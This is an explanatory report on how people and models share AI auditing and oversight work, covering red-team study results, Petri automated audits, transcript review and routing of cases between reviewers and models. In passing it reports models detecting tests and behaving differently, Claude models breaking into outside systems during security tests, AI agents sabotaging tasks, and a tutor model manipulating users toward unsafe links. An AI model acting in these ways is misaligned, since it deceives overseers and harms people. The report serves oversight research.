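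Suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, and messages that auditors wrote themselves in the same condition succeeded 12.9% of the time, a gap that could easily be due to chance. More surprisingly, that 12.9% was about three times the 4.4% that auditors achieved without help. Auditors may have picked up tactics from the suggestions, counted more replies as failures because the Detector had flagged them, or both. All three models were on at once, so the study cannot separate these explanations or attribute any difference in the table to one model. That would take further groups with only one model switched on.

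After the conversation ended, auditors changed little of what the models gave them. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 tests, and auditors recorded the same failure type in 264 of those (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unedited. One auditor wrote that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Park and colleagues suggest that the kind of help explains the contrast. A suggested message gives the auditor something to reason with, while a flag or a drafted report already contains part of the reasoning. This is plausible, but the students also had a reason to hurry. They had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, and improving a report left less time for the next test.

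### Why 96% agreement is hard to interpret

The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 tests, but only 51 tests counted as successes, meaning that the chatbot had failed. At least 224 of the flagged tests were therefore not successes. Auditors' labels matched the Detector's on 264 tests, so they kept its failure type on at least 213 tests that did not count as chatbot failures.

The severity ratings have the same problem. Auditors rated 133 of the assisted tests high or critical, and at least 82 of those were not successes. In the unassisted tests, they rated 35 high or critical but recorded only 11 successes. No Detector was running in those tests, so the form may be part of the cause. Auditors may have used these fields to describe the danger they were testing for, regardless of what the chatbot did.

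The success count has weaknesses too. Another model, GPT-5.2, produced it by extracting each auditor's conclusion from their written reflection and final report. When auditors had help, a model had usually written the report. That model was instructed to name the failure type that the chatbot had violated, even when the Detector had found no failure. The conclusion attributed to an auditor could therefore come from text that the auditor had barely read.

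If the success count is right, auditors agreed with at most 51 of the Detector's 275 flags, or 19%, and the 96% figure provides little evidence about over-reliance. Some auditors did complain that the Detector flagged harmless replies. If auditors accepted nearly all the flags, the success count is far too low. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the conversations without knowing which auditors had help, and this would settle whether the count is right.

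*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with programs that label recordings of AI agents at work. The human reviewer could see the automatic labels, and for 67 of 90 recordings confirmed all of them in one step. The reviewer and the program agreed on one label in all 67 cases, but all of them were one-step confirmations. For another label, which recorded whether an agent had verified its work, the reviewer answered "no" in 75 of 81 cases, so two careless labellers who nearly always said "no" would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was only 0.29.

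An organiser who wants a useful agreement rate should first ask the auditor whether the system failed, and ask for the type and severity only if the auditor says yes. The organiser should also give some cases to people who cannot see the model's label.

### What practitioners needed before acting

The people who receive audit reports have to decide what to do about them. In their second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners for about an hour each. Before seeing the dashboard of grouped reports, they ran a test or two themselves, read some of the students' records and listed the questions they wanted answered. All four worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, so their needs may partly reflect one company's procedures.

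All four people began by asking how often and where tests had succeeded, and how serious the results were, but their next steps differed. One started with the most common failures and asked whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing filter around it. Another put privacy, fairness and policy breaches first, because her team would escalate those however rare they were. A third looked at severity before frequency. A fourth wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered. These differences support keeping the final review with people, since no single ranking would have suited all four.

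The dashboard gave practitioners some view of coverage by showing the number of tests in each category, including unsuccessful ones. One practitioner still wanted success rates for each category so that she didn't have to open many rows one by one.

Practitioners also wanted to repeat tests. They saw the audit as one step in a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, and one asked whether she could replay a successful sequence of messages after a fix. Repeating a test requires a fuller record than a written report. Park and colleagues recommend keeping the goal of the test, the messages in order, the context and the reasons for the verdict. The record should also show which parts a model wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the audited system and the auditing models were running.

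The versions matter because the auditing models change too. Suppose an audit finds 20 failures in March and 8 in June. The chatbot may have improved, but the drop could also come from an updated Detector that flags less or from outdated test suggestions. Rerunning the March conversations through the June Detector would help distinguish these causes.

Practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing models as well as the chatbot. They asked when the test strategies had last been updated and whether the suggestions reflected current techniques. One said her team's job was now "to manage the red teaming agents" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Another warned that generated tests can converge on the average. A model may also share the blind spots of the system it audits. That risk applied in this study because all four HAAC models and the shopping chatbot belonged to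 Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

### Handing over more of the audit

With some tools, models do most of the work, and people write the instructions and read selected results. One of the best known is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for finding behaviour such as deception or flattery in language models. A person writes a short description of a situation and of the behaviour to look for. In one example, the user believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip.

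A testing agent, called the auditor in Petri's documentation, then invents the details, plays the user and simulates any software the audited system tries to use. If one approach fails, the agent can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores each full transcript on dozens of scales, and people sort the transcripts by score and read those that look most interesting.

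| Activity | HAAC | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | A model suggests tests and the auditor chooses | A person describes the situation and a model works out the test |
| Inspect | The auditor reads each reply and decides what to do next | The testing agent does this |
| Reflect | A model flags failures and the auditor confirms or dismisses them | A judge model scores every transcript and a person checks some |
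| Report | A model drafts and the auditor revises | The judge model writes a summary that cites particular messages |
| Synthesise | A model groups the reports | Software sorts and compares the scores |
| Review | Practitioners decide what matters | Researchers decide what to investigate further |

The largest difference is in the "inspect" activity. HAAC needs an auditor present for every reply, so 71 people produced only 310 assisted tests. Anthropic's first demonstration ran 111 instructions with each of five testing agents on each of 14 models, producing 7,770 transcripts.

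Petri is still in use. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, in May 2026, alongside the release of a third version. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made instructions and 38 scoring scales, and estimates that a full run takes a few hours.

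Anthropic uses other methods alongside automated audits. The contents list of one of its alignment assessments includes an automated audit, informal reports from pilot use, monitoring of the model inside the company and a review of training data.

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at varying a situation that a person had described, so it left the instructions to people. Newer models may well be better at inventing situations.

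A more persistent problem is that the audited system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In one of Anthropic's examples, the messages were dated before the audited model's training ended, which could have revealed the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, and the third version can run tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each test from a recording of a real coding session, so the testing agent does not have to invent everything.

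The judge's scores are also uncertain. In Anthropic's early experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models better scores for behavior than other judges did. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to read a representative sample of transcripts themselves, and says Petri is not a substitute for careful human review.

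### What human reading adds

People can read transcripts to check whether an audit worked. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends looking first at the scores for the audit itself, such as whether the testing agent set up a coherent situation, got stuck in a loop or made the audited system suspicious. If any of these scores is poor, the user should read the transcript before drawing conclusions about the audited system. The judge's citations speed this up by pointing to the messages behind each score.

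Reading transcripts can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to score. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, placed in a fictional company, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. They proposed four possible causes and tested each by changing one feature of the situation at a time. Three had substantial effects across several models: how independently the model was acting, whether the company's leaders were involved and whether there was any real wrongdoing. The fourth, dramatic hints such as a statement that the regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on only two models, including the one whose transcripts had suggested the idea. People and models can share the work of explaining behavior in this way, with people forming the hypotheses and models running enough tests to reject one.

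Human readers can also remove false alarms. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), automatic judges labelled the work of AI agents as grounded (roughly, supported by the evidence) or ungrounded. Two people then reviewed 60 cases of each kind without seeing the labels. They agreed with all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30, so by their judgment about half of those flags were false alarms.

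Finding no mistakes in 60 cases is limited evidence that the judges' 18,106 "grounded" labels are correct. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, or almost 900 missed faults. People who read only flagged transcripts can correct false alarms but can't find the faults the judges missed, so a reading plan also needs a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

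UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* uses human readers at two points. People first read a few transcripts and use what they learn to turn a broad question into signals that a program can search for. After the program has run, they check a subset of its results against the right answers. One checker is enough for a question such as whether the agent's code runs, but judging whether an output is harmful may need several because people disagree.

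None of this work compares an automated audit with the same audit plus human readers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Some researchers have also automated the reading. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, Petri produces about 318 transcripts for each audited model. Another agent receives the judge's summaries of the 50 most worrying transcripts and can read any of them in full.

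In a large enough audit, people can read only a tiny fraction of the material. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. An automated scan first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 77 working years.

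Anthropic's original search found only three of the four incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that this search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a separate batch of affected ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases. If the fourth case was not among the first 141,000, reading those more carefully would not have found it, so someone also has to check which transcripts a search leaves out.

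## Measuring whether a person adds anything

Before setting up case-by-case review, an organiser can use cases with known answers to test whether reviewers improve the result. This requires scoring the person alone, the model alone, and both together on the same cases.

### Why the model needs its own score

Many evaluations only compare people who have a model with people who don't. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that this is a weak test because, when the model is more accurate than the people, they can pass by accepting every answer it gives. In that case there is no reason to involve them, unless law or ethics requires it. Complementarity is the stricter test, because the person and model together must also outperform the model alone.

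Medical studies often use the weak test, which compares people working with AI to people working without it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, 86% of evaluations favoured people working with AI. Some of those evaluations measured speed or user acceptance, and the reviewers warn against reading the figure as an estimate of effectiveness.

Large, careful experiments can also fail to measure what a person adds. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. No agent worked alone, so the comparison cannot show what the person working with it contributed.

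Leaving out the person's own score is just as risky. The hypothetical fact-checker in the first section got 82 verdicts right with a model that would have got 80 right alone. If the same fact-checker would get 85 right without the model, using it results in three fewer correct verdicts.

### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers. Three workers answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

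Per 100 questions, unassisted people and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two main models, did as follows.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| **People wrong** | 15.5 | 22.0 | 37.5 |
| **Total** | 65.3 | 34.7 | 100 |

Let H = 1 when the people are right and A = 1 when the model is right, with 0 for wrong. Shi and colleagues define four quantities:

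- **Opportunity:** Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0), the share of cases where a human answer would correct the model. Here it is 12.7%.
- **Risk:** R = P(H = 0, A = 1), the share where a human answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Here it is 15.5%.
- **Ceiling:** O = P(A = 1) + Ω, the score of a perfect chooser that picks a right answer whenever either source has one. Here it is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.
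- **Gain over the better source:** G = min(Ω, R), here 12.7 points.

A perfect chooser adds Ω to the model's score and R to the people's score. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of Ω and R, because the higher score has less room to improve.

The two accuracy scores are not enough to calculate the opportunity. If people and Sonnet had made their errors independently, people would have corrected Sonnet on 21.7 questions in 100 (62.5% of 34.7). They corrected it on only 12.7 because both got many of the same questions wrong. Shi and colleagues define excess joint error as the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Here it is 22.0 − 13.0, or 9 questions in 100. If the two accuracy scores stay fixed, each additional shared error lowers the opportunity and the risk by the same amount.

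An organiser should also ask whether a second model could do the reviewer's job. On the test questions, always choosing the better answer from Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%. Doing the same with either model and people would have scored between 78.1% and 79.1%. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than a model and still be the more useful check. Each human reviewer here was a committee of three, however, and one person would probably have corrected fewer errors.

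The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several tasks because models were already nearly perfect at them. The 12.7% is therefore not a forecast for other work. If a model is right 97% of the time, the opportunity is at most 3%.

Counting cases also treats all errors as equally serious. On household-robot tasks with explicit objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. If an unsafe action is much worse than an unnecessary refusal, the raw counts understate what people add. An organiser can weight each type of error by its seriousness and use those weights to calculate opportunity and risk.

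### Fewer corrections behind a steady score

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance, both adapted from earlier work by Xu and others. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The screen showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people would not simply choose the answer with the highest confidence.

To see what assistance does, the researchers split human accuracy into q1 = P(H = 1 | A = 1), the accuracy on questions the model got right, and q0 = P(H = 1 | A = 0), the accuracy on those it got wrong. Opportunity is the model's error rate multiplied by q0. In the table below, q1, the assisted risk and the assisted ceiling are calculated from the published figures.

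| | Unassisted | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was right (q1) | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was wrong (q0) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Opportunity, per 100 questions | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Risk, per 100 questions | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% |

With the assistance, people corrected about 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors but agreed more often with its right answers. These changes offset each other, so the first row shows almost no difference. However, agreeing with Sonnet's right answers adds nothing if the office already has those answers.

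Showing people alternative answers did not prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people correctly called this deceptive. Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's candidates called it honest, though the right answer was on the screen.

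In the second kind of assistance, Gemini broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but q0 fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which lowered the opportunity from 13.2 to about 8 questions in 100. On one dataset of cultural facts, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work.

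This second method passed the strict test by a small margin. On the 3,163 test questions, assisted committees scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini and 64.6% for unassisted committees. The gain depended on taking the majority vote of three people. In the paper's results, assisted individuals scored on average about one point below Gemini.

These comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot questions, 11 people gave all the unassisted answers, 21 saw candidate answers, and 43 answered smaller questions, so a few unusually good or bad raters could change the result. Each kind of assistance also came from a different model, so nobody can tell whether the method or the model mattered.

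On two datasets, the benchmarked models could search the web, but the versions that helped people could not. "Sonnet was wrong" therefore refers to Sonnet's benchmark answer, which may differ from the advice people saw. On the web-search questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers than without them, perhaps because people were choosing among guesses made without a search.

With all eight datasets weighted equally, individual accuracy on model errors (q0) fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and by 10.8 points with smaller questions. Both drops are well outside their margins of error, but those margins account for the choice of questions and not for differences between groups of raters.

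### Choosing between the two answers afterwards

An organiser could instead leave people unassisted, collect both answers and choose between them. Starting from the model's answers, the accuracy of any such chooser is:

model accuracy + opportunity cases sent to the person − risk cases sent to the person

Sending everything to the unassisted people gives 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5, which is their own 62.5%. Routing helps only if it captures more opportunity than risk.

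Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–model pairing. For each, they tested routing rules, such as taking the more confident answer or using the person's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result in routing's favor, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person or the model alone.

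Some routers helped a little. With Sonnet and unassisted people, the best of three rules based on how consistently each source answered scored 68.0% on the test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The highest possible score was 79.1%, so the router gained about one of the twelve percentage points available.

The confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the three people, whose confidence the researchers measured by how much they agreed.

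Better calibration didn't solve this. A model that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated on average, but a router can't use that confidence to choose which questions to send to a person. Routers can also miss confident errors. On unsafe household tasks, one router missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

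### Two ratios for following and resisting advice

The split into q0 and q1 compares groups of people. To see whether advice changed a particular person's mind, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record an answer before the advice and another after it. Otherwise a reviewer who agrees with a right answer may have followed it or may have known it already. They propose two ratios:

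- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the model's right answer, out of all those where the person started wrong and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps a right answer, out of all those where the person started right and the model was wrong.

The cases behind RAIR are the person's risk cases, and those behind RSR are the opportunity cases. This gives a simple condition for the person's final verdicts to beat the model's. Assume that people keep their answer whenever the model agrees with it, and otherwise choose between their own answer and the model's. They beat the model alone only if:

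RSR × Ω > (1 − RAIR) × R

The left side counts right answers that people keep despite wrong advice, and the right side counts wrong answers that they keep despite right advice. If an individual reviewer with the opportunity (12.7) and risk (15.5) above keeps half of the right answers that the model disputes, that saves 6.35 cases in 100. The reviewer must then accept more than 59% of the model's valid corrections to do better than the model alone.

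Reporting only RAIR or only RSR can mislead. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations made people more willing to accept advice, including bad advice. They raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but lowered RSR by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

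A single combined score can hide whether people catch a model's mistakes. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the combined score, overall appropriate reliance, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no clear difference in how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When a model is usually right, people can raise their combined score just by agreeing with it more often.

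*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can't distinguish accepting wrong advice from rejecting correct advice. Twenty of the studies used novices. Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice may change how they treat it, so an office that won't do this in daily work should compare separate groups instead.

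### What the pooled experiments show

The results from Shi and colleagues fit a wider pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that included the three scores and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

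People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second difference varied with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it.

| Results included | Together, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
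| Creation tasks, with open-ended output | +0.19 |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the people | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is estimated from 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The worse result on decision tasks is discouraging for review, because accepting or rejecting a claim is a decision task. Drafting a report or inventing tests is closer to creation.

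Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. Cabrera and others used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Arithmetic may also explain part of the pattern. People usually had the final say. When the AI is much better than they are, they have many more of their own errors to correct than AI errors to catch, so even moderate under-use of its advice leaves them less accurate than the AI alone. On the bird task, people started out more accurate than the AI and needed only a few good corrections.

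The average is a poor guide to any particular office because 97.7% of the variation between results came from something other than chance differences in who was sampled. Most experiments also used older kinds of AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers generative AI. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

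Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of the recent research cannot show whether the person added anything.

Experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task had better results on both comparisons. This supports dividing work by activity, but other features of those experiments may explain the better results, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The automated extraction also adds uncertainty. A second AI agent found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but it checked only 30 papers, and the researchers' own checks were also small.

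People may also do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 questions, with no practice, and never told people whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

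When people received both explanations and feedback, the result against the better source was positive (g = 0.30). When they received explanations but no feedback, it was negative (g = −0.31). The positive estimate is based on only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. No study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

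### Running the comparison

An organiser can copy the design without its weaknesses. The cases should come from the real queue, and the model tested alone should be the same version, with the same tools, as the one that will advise reviewers. Assigning reviewers at random to work with or without the model lets the organiser measure its effect on their work. Reviewers need practice first, with feedback if the real job will provide any, and nobody should see the same case twice.

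Each condition also needs the same number of people per case. In an early version of their data, Shi and colleagues had about seven unassisted answers per web-search question and about three assisted ones. Larger committees are more accurate, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance. An office that will use one reviewer per case should score individuals. On the test questions, unassisted committees of three were right 64.6% of the time, while individual raters averaged about 59%.

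The scoring software can also introduce errors. On the cultural questions, a program initially discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of answers from people who were given smaller questions, because their screen restricted what they could type. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of smaller questions on the dataset.

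Someone should read the disagreements before trusting the counts, because the answer key may be wrong. People assisted by a model appeared to have over-relied on it when it called the AI agent in one recording suspicious. The researchers then read the recording and found that the agent had leaked data. Where no answer key exists, an organiser can sometimes plant known errors, as researchers have done in peer review.

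Small pilots give imprecise estimates, especially of q0, which is measured only on the cases the model gets wrong. With a model as accurate as Sonnet was here, 200 cases would include about 69 errors. If reviewers caught 37% of those, the true rate could plausibly be between 25% and 48%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 32% to 42%. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so measuring q0 equally well takes more cases.

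## Deciding which cases go to a person

Reviewers may not need to see every case, even when a pilot shows that they correct some of a model's errors. With routing, the model's answer stands on some cases and people decide the others. Moehring thinks, according to Wharton Human AI Research, that automating the decisions a model is confident about and giving people the harder ones may work better than having a person nominally check everything. But the routers that Shi and colleagues tried rarely did better than the better of the person and the model. Two earlier studies, one that found a clear gain from routing and one that found almost none, help explain when it works.

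### Routing by confidence, step by step

Most routers use the model's confidence in its own answer. An organiser can set one up in five steps:

1. **Get a confidence score.** One method is to ask the model the same question many times and take the share of its answers that match the most common one. If 40 of 50 answers say "accurate", the confidence is 80%. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.
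2. **Calibrate the score on labelled cases.** If the model is right on only 75% of the cases where it states 90% confidence, the corrected score for those cases is 75%.
3. **Choose a threshold.** For each possible threshold, combine the model's answers above it with people's answers below it, and calculate the accuracy on labelled cases.
4. **Send the remaining cases to people.** The model's answer stands only where its confidence is above the threshold.
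5. **Test the rule on held-out cases**, meaning labelled cases that played no part in steps 2 and 3. A threshold can look good just because it suits the accidents of one sample.

Shi and colleagues found that calibration can't make a score useful if the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration matters most when a router compares the model's confidence with a person's.

Sending cases to people changes overall accuracy by the share of cases sent, multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the model on those cases. For routing to work, therefore, the model's confidence has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and people have to stay accurate on the cases where the model's accuracy falls.

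The first condition requires the score to be informative when the person and the model disagree, because when they agree it makes no difference whose answer the office uses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert players who worked with AI agents in a question-answering game. When players and agents disagreed, the agents' reported confidence was close to useless for telling who was right. The teams still did better than either people or agents alone.

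### How 280 sentences raised the total by 1.6 points

Jain and colleagues tested routing on their 1,918 sentences. Their fact-checking model rated each sentence 50 times, and a program discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 per sentence. They took the most common rating as the model's answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the model's confidence. They also had 475 online workers rate the sentences without help, and took the majority verdict of about five or six people on each.

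They set the threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 sentences to people. The middle column below follows from the published figures.

| | All 1,918 sentences | 1,638 above the threshold | 280 sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 87.7% | about 92% | 60.5% |
| People right (majority verdict) | 80.6% | about 82% | 71.3% |

Both conditions hold here. The model's accuracy is about 32 percentage points lower on sentences where its confidence is low than on those where it is high, while people's accuracy is only 11 points lower. People are less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the sentences they receive.

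The total still rises only to 89.3%, because a lead of 10.8 points on 280 sentences adds about 30 right answers, or 1.6 points across all 1,918 sentences. Even perfect reviewers could not have raised the total above about 93.5%, because roughly 125 of the model's 236 errors were in sentences that nobody would have checked. Raising the threshold would send people more of those errors, but also many more sentences on which the model does better than they do. Routing was no more accurate than the model alone once the threshold rose above about 0.74.

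The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which skips step 5. However, a range of other thresholds also produced gains. The same threshold gave 90.3% when raters from the same pool had more practice, which is reassuring about the raters but doesn't test the threshold on new sentences.

An office with one reviewer per case should also expect a smaller gain. In a later round, individual raters without assistance were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, and that accuracy would cut the gain to about one point. Some kinds of assistance can raise reviewers' accuracy on these sentences, as the next section explains.

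### A wider test with almost no gain

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their questions covered web facts, long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. They dropped one of their nine datasets because the model got 98.3% of it right, which left people little to correct.

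GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also took the majority answer of three online workers. They used 40% of the questions to calibrate the scores and set thresholds, and tested the routers on the other 952.

The model alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and people alone answered 49.9% correctly. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four questions, over the model alone. For one of those rules, the results by dataset show that three of the four questions were about web facts and one was about science.

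People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router would have answered about 78% of questions correctly. The actual routers achieved very little of this possible improvement, and kept the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

How well the model's confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones depended on the task. On a sample from all eight datasets, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 81% of the time. On the three deception datasets, the figure was about 50%, the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues tried 39 versions of the score, and none did noticeably better on deception. On one of these datasets, which contains recordings of AI agents that may be sabotaging their task, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

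People were also most useful for detecting deception. In one dataset, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. People judged 83.3% of these conversations correctly and the model 81.7%, the only dataset on which people did better. People and the model also made different errors. People noticed social manipulation, such as a chatbot steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats, such as links disguised as educational resources. In the sabotage recordings, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the model detected wrong amounts in routine payments.

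An office could use these patterns to route cases by type instead of by the model's confidence. Xu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They found the patterns by reading a small number of disagreements after the fact, so an organiser would need to check them on new cases first.

The study was far too small to measure a gain of 0.4 points. Its statistical power was 5.4%, so a study like this would detect a true gain of that size about one time in 20, roughly as often as a test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false positive when there is no effect. The researchers had planned for a gain as large as the one Jain and colleagues found and estimated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect it, but they had only 952 left after calibration. The result is compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss.

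### Two answers, or a list of smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. They picked the lowest 10% from most datasets and the lowest 20% from the reasoning puzzles, which gave 122 test questions.

The researchers used the two methods that Shi and colleagues later adapted. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others answered only the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was below 80%, a method the researchers call subtask delegation. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

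The table gives the number of right answers, calculated from the published percentages, with the majority answer counting for people.

| Kind of question | Total | Model alone | People alone | People shown two answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web facts | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
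| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deception | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **46** | **43** | **47** | **36** |

Seeing two answers helped people with long stories, where a suggestion showed them what to look for in the text. It also helped with deception, where a warning from the model led them to recheck behaviour they would otherwise have passed. It did not help with web facts, and on tedious questions people seemed to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. They also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second.

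Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had already got right, which don't need to go to a person. Accuracy on those rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance, whereas in the comparison by Shi and colleagues it clearly fell.

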